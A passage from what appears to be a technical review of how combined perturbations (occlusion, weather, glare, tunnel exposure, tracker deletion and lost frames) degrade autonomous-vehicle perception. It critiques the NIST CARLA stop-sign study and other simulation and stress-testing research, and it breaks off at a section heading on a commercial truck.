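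Arif and colleagues instead used Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of altered images differs statistically from the originals. Users can set a limit and exclude combinations above it. On one image task, images scoring up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. The number of perturbations is not a reliable guide to plausibility, since an image with four scored 0.043 and looked acceptable, while one with three and the same total severity scored 0.088 and looked invalid.

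Arif and colleagues found that two images can score the same on this measure even when one is recognisable and the other is not. Real fog also looks very different from a clear day, so a strict limit on the score could exclude the conditions that most need testing. Comparing altered images with photographs of real bad weather would probably be a better check.

Some combinations also occur far more often than others, yet a covering array may test a common combination and a very rare one only once each. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how engineers use an array to choose ranges of conditions, then draw specific values from those ranges, often according to their real-world probabilities. For glare with occlusion, those probabilities would have to include how often the two occur together, because multiplying their separate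 frequencies would be wrong if, for example, parked vans were more common on streets that face the evening sun.

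## Occlusion, weather and glare on the approach to a stop sign

A detector that eventually finds a stop sign may still find it too late for the car to stop. Scores for single images do not capture this delay, so Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST measured detection along a whole approach in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to send a car towards a stop sign while they varied the weather, the light and the objects around the sign. They conclude that performance drops when occlusion and bad weather combine. The runs they describe partly support this, but none proves that a failure required both.

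### A deadline in metres

The test requires the detectors to recognise the sign while the car can still stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient, a measure of the tyres' grip on the road. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a dry-road coefficient of 0.75, the terms are 13.4 and 12.4 metres, and the total is 25.84 metres. The test sets the deadline at 25.55 metres, probably because that was the nearest point at which the team recorded the detectors' output.

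Vassilev and colleagues call this a comfortable stop, but the formula implies a deceleration of about 7.2 metres per second squared, nearly three-quarters of gravitational acceleration. Passengers would experience that as an emergency stop. Braking at a gentler 3 metres per second squared would take about 43 metres in all, so the deadline is later than a comfortable stop would allow.

Five detectors process the camera images: two versions of YOLO, two of DETR, and RT-DETR. The researchers average the five confidence scores for the stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average must reach 0.75 by the deadline and stay at or above that level as the car gets closer. They chose 0.75 for this scenario and do not offer it as a general safety standard. The simulated car holds its speed whatever the detectors find, so this is not a closed-loop test.

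The first set has 972 runs (3⁵ × 4), which combine three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four scenes. The first scene has a clear view of the sign. A parked ambulance hides a small part of the sign in the second and a moderate part in the third. In the fourth, labelled "high occlusion", a fire truck behind the sign camouflages it. A second set of 1,056 runs uses stronger weather and more obstructions, including trees, poles and graffiti. In clear weather with no obstructions, the average passed 0.75 well before the deadline and kept rising. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight failing simulated runs in detail but do not report how many others failed.

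### An ambulance in front of the sign

Four of the eight runs have the ambulance that hides a moderate part of the sign.

| Run | Weather and light | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear, day | About 0 | About 13.55 m |
| 330 | Heavy rain, some cloud, day | About 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 325 | Heavy rain, night | About 0 | About 12.55 m |
| 689 | Heavy cloud, moderate rain and fog, night | About 0 | 11–12 m |

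In clear weather, the ambulance alone delays recognition until 12 metres past the deadline, or 0.9 seconds at 30 mph. With a one-second reaction time, the car would begin to brake just as it reached the sign. Even with a reaction time of half a second, it could not stop in time, because it would still need 19.1 metres.

One condition is enough to cause these failures, so they are not compound. Bad weather makes the delay slightly worse. Run 330 reaches 0.75 about 1.5 to 2.5 metres later than run 117, which adds less than 0.2 seconds. Run 330 has more cloud as well as rain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rain, and the night runs also change the light. The paper gives no matching result for heavy rain with the sign in full view, so readers cannot calculate from it whether the ambulance and the rain interact.

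In the night-time rain, average confidence also rose and then fell, from 0.68 at 16.55 metres to 0.55 at 13.55 metres, before recovering to 0.75 about a metre later. The dip lasted roughly 0.3 seconds and came after the deadline. Earlier in the approach, a dip like this would matter most if it made the tracker drop the sign.

The full results of the first set could show much more than these four runs. The set covers every combination of its settings, so it includes the clean run, ten runs with one weather or light setting changed, and three with only a vehicle added. Those 14 runs show which conditions the detectors can handle alone. A search of the other 958 could then find every run where the detectors fail on a combination of conditions they handle separately. The ambulance that hides only a little of the sign would be a good place to start, since the detectors are more likely to handle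 it alone.

The published summary charts cannot replace that search. They show that YOLOv8's confidence, averaged over the other settings, falls as fog thickens in all four scenes. A separate chart for each pair of weather settings shows how widely confidence varied, which was most widely in dense fog at night. Vassilev and colleagues treat wide variation as a sign of poor performance, but variation is also small when a detector misses the sign every time, so these charts do not show where the requirement fails.

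### A tree in heavy weather

Run 156 is the best candidate for a compound failure. A tree partly covers the sign, cloud and rain are at their maximum, fog is at 57% and the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon. At the deadline, average confidence is 0.70, only 0.05 below the requirement. It rises above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then drops and fluctuates, and stays high only from about 8 metres. The ambulance cut confidence to zero even in clear weather, so the tree probably hides much less of the sign than the ambulance does.

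Two more runs would show whether the failure in run 156 required both the tree and the weather. One would have the same tree in clear daylight, and the other the same weather and low sun without the tree. The detectors passed the clean run, so if they also met the requirement in both of these, run 156 would be a compound failure. These two runs may already be among the 1,056 in the second set.

Finding out which conditions were necessary would take more work, because the tree, cloud, rain, fog and low sun can be present or absent in 32 combinations. Repeating the main runs would also be wise, because a shortfall of 0.05 could come from the exact position of a few raindrops in one frame.

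Other stop-sign tests in CARLA include some of these controls. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark, pairs each obscured stop sign with the same scene without the obstruction, which isolates the effect of the occlusion but not of any weather added to it. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) varies fog from 5% to 100% in a stopping test, always in heavy rain. It has no runs with fog but no rain, so it can't rule out that a failure in dense fog came from the fog alone.

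### An altered sign and a sun below the horizon

Three runs use a stop sign with altered contrast, texture and colour. Run 438 has clear weather and a high sun. Run 690 also has clear weather, but Vassilev and colleagues report that the sun is directly ahead and creates intense glare. The table gives the average confidence they report at comparable points.

| Distance to the sign | Altered sign, high sun (438) | Altered sign, "glare" (690) |
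|---|---|---|
| 37.55 m | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 25.55 m (deadline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| About 8 m | Stays high from here | Stays high from here |

The altered sign fails the requirement without any glare, so run 690 cannot be a compound failure. Nor does the run show that glare worsened the result at the deadline, where the two averages are about the same. At 19.55 metres, confidence is higher with glare.

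There may have been little glare to measure. The sun's altitude in run 690 is −10 degrees, which is below the horizon on the scale in CARLA's *Python API reference*, where −90 is midnight and 90 is midday. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same angle as night-time in their other runs. The simulator's current code, in *Weather.cpp*, fades direct sunlight out by −10 degrees. According to the developers' comments, an earlier lighting curve fell from 100,000 lux at 1 degree above the horizon to 5 lux at half a degree below. The NIST team may have used another version, but either the published angle is wrong or the run shows twilight instead of a car driving into the sun.

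Even with the sun in the right place, the glare might not be realistic. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the simulator adds effects to the finished image, including lens flare and bloom, which brightens the area around intense lights. Users can switch these effects on or off, but turning them on does not reproduce how light scatters inside a particular car's lens. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and is not photorealistic. They also note that its images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur, although the camera manual includes adjustable motion blur.

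Real sun glare makes traffic signs hard to detect. *GLARE* (2022) is a collection of 2,157 images of American traffic signs in strong sunlight, taken from 33 dashcam videos. Detectors that had done well on ordinary sign images averaged a precision score of 19.4 out of 100 on these images, while detectors trained on glare images averaged 42.3. Glare may not explain the whole difference, because training on the collection also adapts a detector to the cameras and roads in it. Still, the result suggests that a detector's training matters a great deal. The five detectors in the NIST study were all trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and none were trained on CARLA images. The researchers used the same training data so that differences in training would not affect the comparison, but a carmaker would tune its detector for roads.

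Run 842 adds 71% fog and a low sun to the altered sign. Average confidence at the deadline is about 0.02, compared with 0.40 in clear weather. But confidence reaches 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres in the fog, while in clear weather it does not settle at a high level until about 8 metres. Which run looks worse depends on whether one compares confidence at the deadline or the distance at which recognition becomes reliable.

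### What an average of five detectors can hide

Averaging makes the 0.75 requirement hard to meet when any of the five detectors misses the sign. If one misses it, the other four must average about 0.94 for the group to pass. If two miss it, the average cannot exceed 0.60. The 0.70 in the tree run could have come from four detectors at 0.875 and one at zero. In that case, each of the four would have met the requirement alone, and a car using any one of them would have recognised the sign in time.

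Averaging scores across detectors can also hide a compound failure. If one detector handles the tree and the weather separately but fails when they coincide, and another fails under the tree alone, their average would mix the two patterns. Li and colleagues found that detectors' limits differ, so a test for compound failures needs a separate curve for each detector.

The same confidence score also means different things in YOLO and DETR models, and three of the five scores in the NIST average come from DETR or RT-DETR. The individual cutoff of 0.20 and the group requirement of 0.75 may therefore be stricter for some detectors than for others.

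Vassilev and colleagues use the standard deviation of the five scores as a rough measure of perception uncertainty. Disagreement between the scores can reveal that some detectors are performing poorly, but it disappears when they all miss the sign. In run 438, the average score dropped to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, while the scores were closer together than before. The researchers warn that low disagreement combined with low confidence indicates that the whole group has failed. A system that monitored only disagreement would give no warning in that situation.

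### Two drives past a person

The team also manually drove a research vehicle towards a real stop sign partly hidden by a person. The five detectors processed images from the vehicle's camera, and the analysis did not use its lidar or radar.

At 10 mph, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 6 metres. Average confidence passed 0.75 at 28 metres and mostly stayed high until 12 metres. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres and was back above 0.75 at 7 metres. Vassilev and colleagues count this as unsafe because confidence did not stay high. The car still had room to stop when the detectors recovered, and the driver had slowed to around 5 mph. The practical danger would be a car that began braking, then released the brakes when the sign seemed to vanish.

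The 25 mph drive failed more clearly. All five detectors missed the sign from 39 metres down to the 19-metre deadline, and the average did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. The difference between the drives cannot be attributed to speed alone, because there was only one drive at each speed, and the person's position and the car's line of approach could also have changed how much of the sign was visible.

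These drives show that late and fluctuating recognition can occur with a real camera. They did not test the occlusion together with any weather, and the paper reports no matching drive without the person. Vassilev and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say the drives confirm the accuracy of the simulated findings. NIST plans to connect its research vehicle to CARLA in a test system that supplies the simulated scene and receives the driving system's actions, which would allow closed-loop tests of the same conditions.

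### Rain that hides the sign and lengthens the stop

Weather can also cause a failure by lengthening the stopping distance, so that the car must recognise the sign from farther away. For a wet road, Vassilev and colleagues lower the friction coefficient to 0.25, which raises the stopping distance from 25.84 to 50.72 metres. Yet they judge every simulated run, including those in heavy rain, by the dry-road limit of 25.55 metres. A run in heavy rain could therefore pass if the car recognised the sign at 30 metres, although by the same formula it would need about 20 metres more than that to stop. The farthest reading they report in the eight runs is at 43.55 metres, which is less than the wet-road stopping distance.

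In rain, the car recognises the sign later and, separately, needs more road to stop. Together, these effects can prevent the car from stopping in time even if its detectors always recognise the sign early enough for a dry road. The recognition distances in this example are invented.

| Conditions | Sign recognised at | Stopping distance | Can the car stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry road | 60 m | 25.8 m | Yes |
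| Rain in the air, dry-road grip | 40 m | 25.8 m | Yes |
| Clear air, wet road | 60 m | 50.7 m | Yes |
| Rain in the air, wet road | 40 m | 50.7 m | No |

The third row could describe a road just after a shower. The second is hard to find outside a simulator, but an ordinary rain test in CARLA produces it. In the version described in the API reference, weather settings change only the camera image, not the vehicle's physics. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), whose simulator *SceneFactory* calculates grip from water depth and road surface type, point out that most research on bad weather has concentrated on perception and comparatively few studies consider how the vehicle's handling changes.

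The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed friction coefficient. A value of 0.25 is towards the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.6 range that Vassilev and colleagues give for wet or icy asphalt. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for simulated vehicle motion, uses 0.70 for wet asphalt, while *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses 0.4 for rain and 0.28 for snow. The table shows the results of the NIST formula for all three sets of values, at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time.

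| Source of the coefficients | Dry | Wet | Dry stopping distance | Wet stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25.8 m | 50.7 m |
| *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25.1 m | 36.7 m |
| *VehDyn* | 0.85 | 0.70 | 24.4 m | 26.7 m |

A wet road adds 2 to 25 metres to the stopping distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car in the last row of the invented example would stop with about 3 metres to spare. Deep water can reduce friction far below any of these values. The model in *SceneFactory* predicts almost complete loss of grip at 50 km/h on one common type of asphalt once the water is a millimetre deep.

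The standards ISO 34502 and 34503 name weather, visibility and road surface as key elements of a test scenario, according to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain. Simulation can include all three. *OSC2Runner* (2026), which presents a tool for running scripted scenarios in CARLA, sets the road's friction explicitly to compare braking from 80 km/h on dry and wet asphalt. The NIST runs would need a deadline recalculated for each surface and recordings that begin farther from the sign to account for road surface.

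A driving system can also respond by slowing down. By the NIST formula, a car on the wet road would have to approach at about 20 mph to stop within the dry-road distance. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that makes this kind of adjustment. Every two seconds, a vision-language model classifies the road surface, weather and lighting from the front camera. The system uses these labels to estimate grip and how reliably it can see ahead, then limits the car's acceleration, steering and following distance accordingly.

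In closed-loop CARLA tests, this controller completed every trial. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the adjustments for grip and visibility complemented each other, as expected if rain causes two separate problems. The trials covered lane keeping and car following, so they do not show how the controller would handle a partly hidden stop sign. The controller also estimates road conditions from a camera image, and the same rain that makes the road slippery can degrade that image.

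## How one perturbation weakens the system for the next

The weather and obstructions in the NIST stop-sign runs stayed the same throughout each approach. On a real road, shadows, glare and parked vans come and go, and one can affect how the system perceives the next through the camera's exposure settings, the system's track of the object and, in many newer models, stored information from earlier images.

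### A camera set for the dark

Automatic exposure controls how long the sensor collects light (the exposure time) and how much the camera amplifies the signal (the gain). Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a method for designing a camera together with its exposure control, model the brightness of a pixel as

brightness = exposure time × gain × incoming light,

with a ceiling of 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. In a tunnel or deep shadow, the camera raises exposure time and gain to keep the picture readable. Each frame determines the settings for the next, so the first frame in sunlight still has the tunnel's settings.

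Saturation then slows the recovery, because a pixel at 255 doesn't show how far the light exceeds the ceiling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a simple controller aims for a brightness of 100 and rescales the exposure in proportion to its last reading. If the light outside is 50 times stronger than in the tunnel, the road should read 5,000 but reads 255, so the controller cuts the exposure by a factor of 2.55 instead of 50. Without the ceiling, the next three frames would read 1,961, 769 and 302, so they saturate too. The fifth frame, at 118, is the first usable one. At ten frames a second, the four saturated frames cover 0.4 seconds.

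If the car had come from open shade, which is ten times as bright as the tunnel, the same sunlight would have saturated only one frame. The tunnel therefore adds three lost frames to the one that would have been lost anyway, so the two perturbations interact even though they never appear in the same image.

Going from bright to dark seems to do less damage than the reverse. Yan and colleagues switched a simulated scene abruptly between day and night. When the scene turned bright, a controller that used only the average brightness of the previous frame often saturated, while neural-network controllers avoided this by choosing more moderate settings. When the scene turned dark, all the methods performed about as well as they did in constant darkness. Yan and colleagues give example images for this test but no scores.

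Long exposures also make flashing lights more disruptive. *PaniCar* filmed a parked car with emergency lights from five metres away in the dark, using ten shutter speeds from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second. The slower the shutter, the more the detector's confidence in the car fluctuated. The test used only one car and a phone camera with the shutter set by hand, but a camera with automatic exposure would also tend towards longer exposures in the dark.

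A camera's exposure can be wrong for part of a scene even before the car leaves a tunnel. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built self-driving car that detected a green traffic light, then entered a ten-metre tunnel. The camera adjusted to the dark interior and overexposed everything beyond the exit, including the traffic light. The light detector made an error, and the car slowed unnecessarily. The team suggested using several cameras with different exposures, or planning the exposure before the car reaches a tunnel.

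### Measured delays at tunnel exits

In *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection*, Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues (2021) drove a camera car through road tunnels in Ontario and ran a program that estimates the car's movement by matching points between images. With the camera's built-in exposure control, the program lost track of the movement in all eight drives, each time because the images at a tunnel exit were too bright. With a neural network that adjusted the camera's settings before the light changed, the program tracked the movement throughout all eight. A detector relying on the built-in control would receive the same washed-out images, though the test did not involve tracking pedestrians.

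Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied neuromorphic synergy for lighting-robust machine vision to see in extreme bright*, measured the effect on object detection. Their exposure control uses an event camera, whose pixels report brightness changes within microseconds at any exposure setting. The researchers compared this control with a fixed exposure and three published controllers that rely on ordinary images. The table gives mean average precision out of 100.

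| Exposure control | Simulated tunnel exit | Real highway tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Event camera | 55.7 | 73.4 |
| Based on image motion and saturation | 39.5 | Not reported |
| Based on image gradients | 35.7 | 49.8 |
| Fixed at the start | 26.1 | Not reported |
| Based on the brightness histogram | 24.3 | 42.5 |

The simulation tested every method on the same exit, so the differences come from exposure control, not from the difficulty of the bright scene. The histogram controller did slightly worse than leaving the exposure alone.

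With the event camera, the detector found a pedestrian in the road about 460 milliseconds earlier than with the other methods. The difference may be larger, because the example images label the other methods as still failing at the later moment. The simulated car left the tunnel at about 200 km/h, a speed at which it travels nearly 26 metres in 460 milliseconds. At 30 mph it would travel about 6 metres, although a slower car also gives the camera more time to adjust as the exit fills the view. On the real highway, detection with the gradient-based controller failed for about 2.5 seconds. All the comparison methods come from research, and production car cameras may adapt faster.

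In *Learning to Control Camera Exposure via Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2024), the controller reached a good exposure in three frames on a set of scenes photographed at many exposure settings, while an earlier method that searches by trial took about 30. At ten frames a second, that is 0.3 seconds versus about 3 seconds. The earlier method was a weak baseline for sudden changes because, as Tomasi and colleagues point out, its designers intended it for steady or slowly changing light.

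Better exposure control also helps outside tunnels. In *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained exposure control together with the detector and improved mean average precision by 6.6 points over conventional methods across varied driving scenes.

### How a tracker starts and ends a track

A few lost frames matter only if the rest of the system can't compensate for them. Trackers usually have a confirmation rule and a deletion rule. The confirmation rule requires several detections before a new track counts as a real object, so that a single false box does not make the car brake. The deletion rule removes a track after a set number of consecutive misses, so that the car does not keep reacting to an object that is no longer there. Between the last detection and deletion, the tracker estimates the object's position from its previous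 speed and direction.

Both rules involve a compromise. Stricter confirmation filters out more false boxes but delays the response to a real pedestrian. A longer wait before deletion bridges longer gaps in detection but leaves phantom objects on the road and makes the estimated positions less reliable. If a woman walking at 1.5 metres per second stops just as the detector loses her, a tracker that keeps moving her forward at that speed will be 1.2 metres off after 0.8 seconds.

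### Four frames of shadow, four of glare

For example, a tracker might run at ten frames a second, confirm a track after three consecutive detections and delete it after five consecutive misses. Suppose it has already confirmed a track of a pedestrian when shadow hides her from the detector for four frames, and glare then hides her for another four.

| Sequence | Consecutive misses | Her track |
|---|---|---|
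| Shadow only | 4 | Survives |
| Glare only | 4 | Survives |
| Shadow, then glare at once | 8 | Deleted at the fifth miss |
| Shadow, one clear frame, then glare | 4, then 4 | Survives |

In the third row, the tracker deletes her track at frame 5, the first frame of glare. The detector finds her again in frames 9, 10 and 11, and the tracker confirms a new track at frame 11. The car has no confirmed track of her for 0.6 seconds, during which it travels 8 metres at 30 mph. In the last row, a single detection resets the count of misses, so the tracker keeps the track.

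The loss of the track is a compound failure in which four misses from shadow and four from glare add up and exhaust the tracker's time margin. Shadow and glare do not interact, and eight frames of shadow alone would also delete the track. The outcome depends heavily on the deletion rule. In the stopped-car example from Salvi and colleagues, the tracker loses the car after nine misses, and with that limit the pedestrian's track would survive all eight.

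The two events can interact if the camera adjusts its exposure slowly. Suppose the sun alone would saturate one frame but saturates four when it follows a deep shadow, as in the exposure example. The total then rises from five misses to eight, and the extra three come from the order of events. If the sun came first, the camera would not yet have adjusted to the shadow, so the shadow could not prolong the glare. Because small changes in order and timing can decide the outcome, researchers have turned to automated search for harmful sequences.

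A newly confirmed track lacks the history of the one it replaced. It starts with three positions over 0.2 seconds. If each position can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the speed calculated from the first and last can be wrong by up to 3 metres per second, about twice walking pace. The car may therefore detect a person but still predict her path badly. Lost tracking history also contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

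### Why runs of misses matter more than the miss rate

In the worked sequence, the detector misses every frame under a perturbation, but more often a perturbation only raises the chance of a miss. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames under one perturbation and in 60% under two. If misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in five given consecutive frames rises from 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. This is a 32-fold increase because the chance of a miss doubles in each of the five frames.

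Over a longer approach of 20 frames, or two seconds, the chance of at least one run of five misses rises from about 2.8% to 48%. This is a smaller relative increase, but the risk is higher. A perception score can therefore fall smoothly as perturbations are added while the rate at which the tracker deletes a pedestrian's track rises abruptly.

Independence is unlikely, though. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and a saturated camera loses several in a row. Suppose that after any miss, the next frame is also a miss 80% of the time. The chance of five straight misses is then

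overall miss rate × 0.8⁴.

At a miss rate of 30%, this gives a 12% chance, about 50 times the chance if misses were independent. Raising the miss rate to 60% now only doubles the chance, to 25%. How long misses last matters more than how common they are. If the second perturbation also makes misses last longer, so that 90% are followed by another, the chance rises to 39%.

### Wrong boxes can outlast missing ones

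When the detector misses a pedestrian, her track only becomes more uncertain. But a misplaced box alters her estimated position and speed, which the tracker uses to predict where to look for her next. Research on deliberate attacks shows how long such an error can persist.

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on a camera-based detector and tracker with recorded driving scenes. Attacks aimed only at the detector had to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect the track, because the tracker tolerates occasional errors. An attack aimed at the tracker succeeded nearly every time with an average of three altered frames, and could make an object appear to move into or out of the car's path. In *BankTweak* (2024), a later attack on trackers, the tracker kept swapping objects' identities after the attack had stopped.

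These success rates do not apply to weather, but partial occlusion also puts boxes in the wrong place. For example, when a van hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector draws a box around only her upper body. If glare then hides her completely, the tracker has to continue from a bad estimate of her position. It is unclear how dangerous this is in practice, since a steady drift in reported position had no significant effect on collisions in Nascimento and colleagues' junction simulations.

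### Models that store past frames

Many newer perception models combine images from several cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings, known as a bird's-eye view. Some also store information from earlier frames and merge it with the current one. This memory can fill a short gap, but it can also carry an error from one frame to the next.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests both effects with RoboBEV, a benchmark of camera failures and image corruptions. One test drops frames at random, with a probability of one third, two thirds or five sixths. The table gives results for models with and without memory. The scores combine detection precision with errors in properties such as position and speed. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

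| Model | Memory | Score on clean images | Share kept with lost frames | Score with lost frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | None | 0.422 | 62% | 0.260 |
| BEVFormer (base) | Yes | 0.517 | 58% | 0.302 |
| SOLOFusion | Short only | 0.391 | 56% | 0.219 |
| SOLOFusion | Long only | 0.485 | 51% | 0.249 |
| SOLOFusion | Short and long | 0.538 | 64% | 0.346 |

Memory alone does not make a model robust to lost frames. SOLOFusion with only one kind of memory scored lower than DETR3D, which has none, while the version with both kinds scored highest. Other parts of a model also matter, since two sizes of BEVerse, another model with memory, kept 65% and 50% of their clean scores. Training on corrupted images hardly helped with lost frames, raising BEVFormer's score from 0.302 to 0.307, although it doubled its score in snow.

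Random dropping is also a limited test of long gaps. The chance of losing a given run of five frames is only 0.4% at the mildest level, compared with 40% at the harshest.

Xie and colleagues measured how errors build up by comparing BEVFormer's internal representations of corrupted and clean images. The error grew over consecutive corrupted frames because the model processed each new frame using memory that earlier frames had already damaged. The error stayed smaller than it was without memory at every step, but the model would still be in a worse state for a second perturbation that arrived late in the sequence than for one that arrived early. Models with memory were also generally better at estimating other vehicles' speed, but their errors rose markedly even when the lighting changed only slightly.

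*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for how a model uses its memory when the current image is poor. It tests them on corrupted images and scores how well the predicted areas occupied by vehicles overlap the true ones.

| Information used | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 15.5 |
| Past and current frames, merged by attention | 20.2 |
| Past and current frames, merged recurrently | 22.3 |
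| Past frames only, used to predict the present | 30.1 |

The best design ignored the current frame and predicted the present scene from the stored one and the car's own movement, so the new corruption could not affect the result. However, it can't predict anything new. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of a car driving unexpectedly into the scene, and the same is true of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

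The full system therefore makes the prediction first, then searches the current frame for information consistent with it. A learned control sets how much of that information to add. This improved the overlap score for all four models tested, for example from 26.7 to 29.0 for the LSS model. But the system assesses what is reliable by comparing it with the prediction, and a pedestrian who has just appeared is missing from the prediction. The published scores cover vehicles in general, with no separate result for objects that first appear while the images are corrupted.

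The system appears to rely heavily on its memory. As fog thickened from the mildest level to the most severe, the score of LSS alone fell from 13.9 to 6.6, while the score with RESBev barely changed, from 28.5 to 28.3. But the system must also have kept drawing useful information from the foggy images as the traffic moved, because its score fell only from 28.4 to 27.9 when every frame in a sequence of 50 was foggy.

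Each of those 50-frame sequences contained only one type of corruption. During training, Zhuo and colleagues chose the corruptions for the past and current frames separately, so training may have included some mixed pairs, but they report no test in which one corruption replaces another partway through a sequence. A small change to the existing test would cover this case by darkening the first 25 frames, overexposing the rest, and comparing results on the second half with those from runs in which only the first half, only the second half, or neither is corrupted.

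## Searching for harmful sequences in recorded and simulated driving

A perturbation that changes over time can follow far more sequences than anyone could test. Three levels of rain over 20 time steps give about 3.5 billion sequences, many of which may be harmless. Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to find the most likely of the sequences that make a system fail. One well-known application was to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The program searched for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

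### The likeliest way to fail

The method treats a drive as a series of decisions, which the search program makes instead of the car. At each step the program, called the agent, picks a disturbance x, such as a level of rain. The simulator applies it and the system under test responds. The agent needs no access to the system's inner workings. It only has to know whether the system has failed and how likely each disturbance was, according to a model of the environment. Among all sequences that end in failure, it tries to find the one with the largest value of

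p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T),

where p(x₁) is the probability of the first disturbance and T is the number of steps. The product assumes that each disturbance is independent of the ones before it.

The agent learns by trial and error from a reward. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, set the reward at each step to

- log p(x) while the run continues,
- 0 once the system has failed,
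- −α if the run ends without a failure, where α is a large penalty.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the likeliest one.

Suppose that at each of three steps there is an 80% chance of no disturbance, an 18% chance of a mild one and a 2% chance of a severe one. The system withstands one mild disturbance, but fails by the end of the run if it meets two mild ones or a single severe one. (These numbers are invented.)

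| Sequence | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none, none | 51.2% | −0.67 | Survives |
| Mild, none, none | 11.5% | −2.16 | Survives |
| Mild, mild, none | 2.6% | −3.65 | Fails |
| None, severe, none | 1.3% | −4.36 | Fails |

Two mild disturbances are about twice as likely as one severe one, so the agent should learn to choose them. With α at 100, any run without a failure scores below −100, which is worse than either failure. If α were 1, the undisturbed run would score −1.67, better than either failure, and the agent would learn to add no disturbances.

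The sequence with the highest reward here is a compound failure, because the system withstands either mild disturbance alone. But the reward has no term for compound failures. If severe disturbances had a probability of 5%, the agent would choose a single severe one instead.

### Rain on recorded lidar scans

Delecki and colleagues applied the method to a lidar system with a separate detector, tracker and prediction module. They used 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They counted tracking as failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres.

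The first experiment deleted lidar points from a single vehicle. Each point had a 10% chance of disappearing, so every extra deletion made a sequence nine times less likely. At first the agent deleted points at every step, but it eventually found that deleting 15 points from the front of the vehicle, all at the third step, was enough to turn the detected heading by almost 180 degrees. The system then predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. An existing attack called ISO, which removes the points that matter most to the detector, deleted 112 points across all steps.

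Although the search was over sequences, it ended with a single disturbance at one moment. The vehicle was also turning and passing out of view, so natural occlusion may have contributed. Deleting the same share of points from a fully visible vehicle would have helped separate the effect of the deletion from that of the occlusion.

In the main experiment, the agent chose a rain rate at each step, and software altered the scan by removing points, shifting them and adding false echoes. Heavy rain was 20, 30 or 40 millimetres an hour, and lighter rain was 5, 10 or 15. The table compares the search with ISO and with random choices of rain.

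| Method | Scenes with a failure found | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points changed in the whole scan | Observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.8 |
| Search, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.1% | 7.5 |
| Random, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.9% | 12.2 |
| Search, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.0% | 8.6 |
| Random, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.5% | 13.9 |

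In heavy rain, the search found failures in twice as many scenes as random choice did. It also found shorter sequences. Its disturbances on the affected vehicle were much smaller than ISO's, but their difference from the random ones was within the margin of error. A vehicle with 1,000 lidar points would lose less than half a point on average, so most of these failures presumably came from shifted or false points.

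All the failures in the table were tracking failures. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction errors over 15 metres, the search found them in 29.3% of scenes, random choice in 21.9% and ISO in none. In one scene the car was waiting at a traffic light while a vehicle on its left pulled away. The rain made that vehicle appear to turn into the car's lane, which could cause needless hard braking.

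The rain varied over time, but the researchers did not combine it with any other perturbation. They excluded vehicles that met the failure criterion without rain, so the run without rain serves as the clean baseline. They do not report replaying the failures with the rain removed from one step at a time. The simulator can repeat a sequence exactly, and the failures took about eight observations, so about eight replays per failure would show which steps were necessary.

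### A commercial truck in simulation

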